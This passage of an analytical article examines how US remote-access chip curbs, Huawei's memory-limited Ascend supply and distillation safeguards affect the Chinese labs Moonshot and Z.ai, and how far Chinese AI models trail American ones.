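Several other Chinese companies sell AI chips, and Bloomberg's sources said Cambricon had been filling orders Huawei could not meet. Cambricon's chips are popular with ByteDance. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expected the two companies to dominate sales for Chinese AI servers. Moonshot might be able to rent Alibaba's T-Head chips, and Hygon's chips can run Z.ai's GLM-5. Moore Threads has a head start with Kimi because its chips already run programs written for Moonshot's attention kernels. But buying elsewhere does not avoid the shortage, because the other makers need Chinese HBM too. Epoch AI's estimate leaves them a quarter of CXMT's output in 2026, enough for about 70,000 chips with as much memory as the smaller 950DT. Some will have foreign stock left or use slower memory. Cambricon has already raised the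 price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and two smaller makers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, have raised prices by similar amounts.

### Renting and building

Moonshot rents its chips, so it needs a cloud company that already has Ascends and is willing to part with them. To match 8,000 B300s, it would need at least 33,000 950DTs, about a tenth of the 2026 supply. The cards alone would cost 8.3 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) to buy. At the rental price reported in December, about 15 yuan per chip per hour, they would cost

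33,000 × 15 × 8,760 ≈ 4.3 billion yuan a year

or about $650 million. That rent is probably out of date or available only for small orders, since an owner would need 23 months of uninterrupted use just to recover the price of the card.

Timing is a harder problem for Moonshot than price. Its foreign suppliers have to stop providing large clusters on 17 February unless they get a licence, while chips from wafers started in November will not be ready until summer. Between those dates, Moonshot can rent only chips that others already have. Alibaba needs chips for its own models, and Huawei Cloud also has to supply DeepSeek and the large internet companies. Moonshot is more likely to find several blocks of a few thousand chips than one cluster large enough to pretrain Kimi K4. It could use the smaller blocks for inference and reinforcement learning.

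Z.ai is better placed because it has a site, power and more than 100,000 Chinese chips already in use. If all of those were Ascends made in 2026, they would be about 7% of the year's production, a plausible share for a customer that committed early. Filling the rest of its 1-gigawatt data centre will be harder. The site could power roughly 670,000 chips, equal to 45% of the Ascends Huawei will make this year. The $4 billion that Z.ai raised in July would buy about 107,000 950DT cards, with nothing left for servers, networks or buildings. Z.ai will therefore have to fill the site over several years, probably with more than one make of chip. Its purchase of the software company XCore Sigma should make it easier to use different makes.

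## Do the curbs slow the two labs or strengthen Huawei?

Over the next year or so, the curbs will probably hurt the two labs more than they help Huawei, because Huawei already sells every chip it can make. In the longer term, the reverse may be true, since software that engineers write for Ascend now will make Huawei's later chips more useful. Z.ai's next flagship model is already late and Moonshot's may be too, but the chip rule is only one of the causes.

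### The delays

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. It then hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report carried in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, and partly blamed the original delay on American labs' safeguards against distillation.

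The original delay must have begun before the rule took effect on 19 November, because training a model of about 3 trillion parameters takes months and one due that month should have been almost finished. The further delay was still a forecast in late November. Data centres abroad can keep serving their existing Chinese customers until 17 February, so Z.ai had not necessarily lost access to any chips yet, though some operators may have stopped early.

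In the meantime Z.ai has GLM-5.4, which is built on an older base of 750 billion parameters. If it matches models three or four times its size, as Z.ai says, customers will lose little by waiting.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major models. It expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 would move from around January 2027 to around the middle of the year. This is Moonshot's worst case, since it can still rent small blocks of chips abroad without a licence. The six-month interval depends on counting Kimi K2.5, from early 2026, as a major model, because K2 and K3 were a year apart.

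A doubling of the six months is less than the loss of chips alone would suggest, since most of Moonshot's Nvidia chips are abroad. If Moonshot lost 80% of its computing power and did the same work with the rest, six months would become 30. It must therefore expect to replace much of what it loses or do less work, or else much of the six months must go to things that don't depend on chips. K4 was going to need more computing power than K3 anyway. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) relayed a report in July that K4 would be significantly larger.

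### The accusations of distillation

In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. Constantin notes that American labs have accused Z.ai of distillation too.

Moonshot has denied that K3 is a distilled copy of existing models. A company representative attributed K3's gains to its original architecture, according to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). Moonshot did develop new methods for K3, including the attention mechanism that makes the model hard to move to Ascend. But a lab can design its own architecture and still train the model partly on another model's answers, so the denial doesn't rule out what Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

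The number of exchanges gives some idea of where distillation would matter. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, 23 million of them would contain

23 million × 2,000 = 46 billion tokens

or about 0.15% of the 30 trillion tokens that a model like K3 might learn from in pretraining. That is very little for pretraining but a great deal for post-training, which uses far less text.

A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards have slowed the company's work and that it has started distilling from Google and Meta models instead. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. Many other Chinese developers have also turned to Google, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder but have not stopped it.

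### Telling the causes apart

The two explanations predict different patterns of delay:

| What to look for | If distillation safeguards are the main cause | If the loss of chips is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stage that runs late | Post-training | Pretraining |
| Start of the delays | September 2026 | After 19 November, and worse after 17 February |
| Labs affected | Those that relied on American models' answers, whatever their chips | Those that rent large clusters abroad |
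| Updates to existing models | They slow down too | They continue, while new base models slip |

The best evidence so far is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 23 October, after the safeguards had tightened but while it could still rent large clusters abroad. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot built the model on the same base as K3 and used substantially more computing for reinforcement learning. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, gave it a score of 55, ahead of every American model except Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

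佘 considers this a direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. The point is fair, but Moonshot may have collected useful answers before September. It also reportedly complained that the safeguards slowed it down, and a slowdown is compatible with a good release in October.

K3.1 Pro also suggests that the two causes make each other worse. A lab can use reinforcement learning to replace some of what it would otherwise copy, but generating the answers takes a lot of computing. A lab that can no longer distil therefore needs more chips, which the rule has made harder to get.

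GLM-5.5's size may be a third problem, which Reuters' sources did not mention. The model has four times as many parameters as GLM-5, and Z.ai has never released one that large. Labs often run into trouble when they scale up that much, even with plenty of chips.

The most useful evidence would be the dates of GLM-5.5's training. If Z.ai finished pretraining before November and then spent months on post-training, the safeguards probably mattered more than the rule. The rule probably mattered more if Z.ai had to stop pretraining when a foreign cluster became unavailable. For Moonshot, a US licence for one of its suppliers would be a good test. If Moonshot got the chips it wanted and K4 still slipped to mid-2027, access to chips was not the main cause of the delay.

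### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap with American models range from about two months to ten. The Information reported on internal discussions at DeepSeek in October, which Parekh summarises. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, made a similar comparison using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index. In October it also published a separate estimate for cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

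| Source | Models | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | Best Chinese and American | Their own judgement | 3 to 6 months, or 9 if distillation becomes impossible |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Time to match an earlier score | 93 days |
| yaroslavvb, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed | Broad index | 4 months on average |
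| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The DeepSeek researchers' nine-month figure depended on American labs shutting off distillation completely. They discussed it in October, before the chip rule, so it is not an estimate of the rule's effect. Later coverage, such as *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), linked the figure to export controls as well as distillation.

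Most of the other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro.

How far behind open models appear depends heavily on the test. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, or the benchmark's questions can accidentally end up in the training data. Private benchmarks avoid most of this, which may be why open models appear about four months further behind on them. Models are also better at some subjects than others, and the average score in a broad index can obscure a weak subject such as cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is only a relative weakness, however. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox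 browser before users had received the fixes.

Future cybersecurity comparisons may also understate what Moonshot can do, because it reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights. That reduction can't explain Epoch AI's estimate, which came out a week before the model.

The time between releases also matters, because a lab's gap is smallest on the day it releases a model and grows until the next one. Suppose each new Kimi is three months behind American models when it comes out, and those models improve steadily. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, the gap grows from three months to nine and averages six. If it takes 12 months, the gap grows from three months to 15 and averages nine. Moonshot's worst case would therefore add three months to its average gap, even if K4 were as competitive on release as its predecessors. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro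 would reduce that increase.

K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index in October, but 11 to 12 points behind by 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer models from American labs probably account for much of the wider gap, though Artificial Analysis may also have changed how it calculates the index.

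Three to six months is a reasonable estimate of the general gap for Z.ai and Moonshot in late 2026. The private benchmarks give good reason to think it could be larger on unfamiliar tasks.

### Can China replace the computing power?

Supporters of the controls argue that China cannot soon replace the computing power it loses. Anthropic called for tighter export controls in July (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). House committee chair John Moolenaar has backed the remote-access rule as a way to protect America's lead.

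Their best evidence is the gap in computing power. A researcher on Bloomberg Technology estimated that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled chips each provide about a third of China's share, so Chinese-made chips in China provide about 3% of the world total. The figure for smuggled chips is especially uncertain.

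Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told the same programme that the gap could widen over the next two years as American companies install more powerful Nvidia chips. Sun thinks Chinese chips can handle some inference, but that training frontier models requires the most advanced processors. The claim about training is slightly too strong, since Meituan and others have pretrained very large models on Chinese chips, although none has publicly pretrained a frontier model on them.

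Delays at companies with more resources than Moonshot support Sun's general view. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow. Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028.

Chip controls didn't stop Chinese labs from making progress, as sceptics can point out, but those controls had large loopholes, and the labs' record doesn't show what happens once the loopholes close. At the time, the labs were training on rented Nvidia chips and had easier access to American models' answers. Measurements also differ on whether the labs were catching up. On yaroslavvb's measure, the gap shrank from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025.

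How much would closing them matter? *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article first published by Fortune, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI computing power. Without that quarter, the same work would take

1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33

times as long, so a six-month project would take eight months. Chinese labs as a whole would slow down noticeably, but much less than Moonshot, which depends far more on chips abroad.

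They may not lose the whole quarter. The article criticizes the rule for not controlling the renting itself, and calls for the Senate to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January. Parekh lists leases through intermediaries among Chinese labs' remaining options.

Another objection is that shortages push labs to use their chips more efficiently, as with MiniMax's M4 and perhaps GLM-5.4. These efficiency gains help China in absolute terms, but not necessarily relative to the United States, because Chinese labs publish many of their methods and model weights, and American labs can use the same ideas on far more chips.

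### Do the curbs build up Huawei?

Jensen Huang has long argued that keeping Nvidia out of China helps its competitors there. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the United States should want Chinese developers to keep building on American technology, and warned that excluding Nvidia could produce two separate ecosystems. *Part 2* of the newsletter aiproem's analysis of DeepSeek V4 describes his argument as more convincing since that model's release.

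The argument that the curbs strengthen Huawei is strongest for **software**. Huawei needed a leading model that many customers wanted to run, so that engineers would find and fix weaknesses in its software, and DeepSeek V4 was such a model. According to the newsletter aiproem, DeepSeek delayed V4 by almost three months to make it run properly on Huawei's chips, a delay most other labs could not have withstood. DeepSeek's engineers can then design the next model with Ascend in mind, and the work gets easier each time. DeepSeek has since given other labs much of its Ascend software. The newsletter limits its conclusion to inference and says V4 doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for frontier training.

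The two labs' choices also fit Huang's prediction. Z.ai, which could no longer buy American chips, moved much of its serving to Chinese ones, while Moonshot, which could still rent Nvidia chips abroad, is not known to run any service on Ascend. Customer demand also influenced Z.ai's move, since many of its customers wanted domestic hardware anyway. The rule's possible effect on GLM-5.5 suggests that Z.ai still depends on American chips for training after nearly two years of restrictions.

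The argument that the curbs strengthen Huawei by bringing it **customers and money** is weaker for now. Huawei cannot make many more training chips until it gets more high-bandwidth memory, so if Moonshot gets some in 2027, another customer will probably get fewer. Extra demand may let Huawei charge more and invest the profit, but Huawei expected only about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for all of 2026. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for a single quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

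A stronger reply to Huang is that Beijing would have protected Huawei's market anyway. The US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*. Nvidia sold perhaps 80,000 chips under licence in its last full quarter before the halt. At that pace it would have needed about two and a half years to deliver the rest. Nvidia may have been short of chips to send, but Chinese officials were also restricting imports and pressing companies to buy domestic products. More American licences might therefore not have taken many customers from Huawei.

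That reply works for direct sales but not for renting chips abroad, which Beijing hardly restricted. A lab such as Moonshot could train on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, keep its CUDA software and do without Huawei's chips. The remote-access rule removes much of that choice, so Huang's argument applies better to it than to the older export controls.

### Over what period?

Both arguments can be right because they concern different periods. Until about 2028, chip supply is likely to matter most, and China will be short of chips. Huawei's Eric Xu expects supply to catch up around 2029 or later. By then, Chinese engineers will have spent several more years improving Ascend's software, and Nvidia may find it hard to win customers back even if both governments let it try.

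aiproem makes the same point about the controls: someone can consider them necessary for national security and still accept that they encourage China to build its own technology. Some Chinese commentators also see both effects. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, told the Global Times that the restrictions had raised costs and uncertainty but had encouraged Chinese companies to coordinate their investment. He cautioned that this might not close the computing gap overnight, a notable admission in a newspaper that usually stresses China's progress.

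Much of the remaining disagreement is about how valuable a delay is. People who expect AI to transform military power within two or three years may gladly accept a stronger Huawei in 2030 in exchange for a few months' lead now, while those who expect slower change will worry more about losing the Chinese market and the influence that comes with it. The best-known advocates also have money at stake. Nvidia would like to sell chips in China, and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs that charge much less.

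The next important test may come from Alibaba, which says it will train its next-generation model on Chinese chips. According to Sun, companies are watching how soon such models appear and how they compare with models trained on Nvidia chips. Alibaba is reportedly using chips from its own T-Head unit, so a strong model would suggest that Chinese labs can manage without Nvidia but would not necessarily benefit Huawei.
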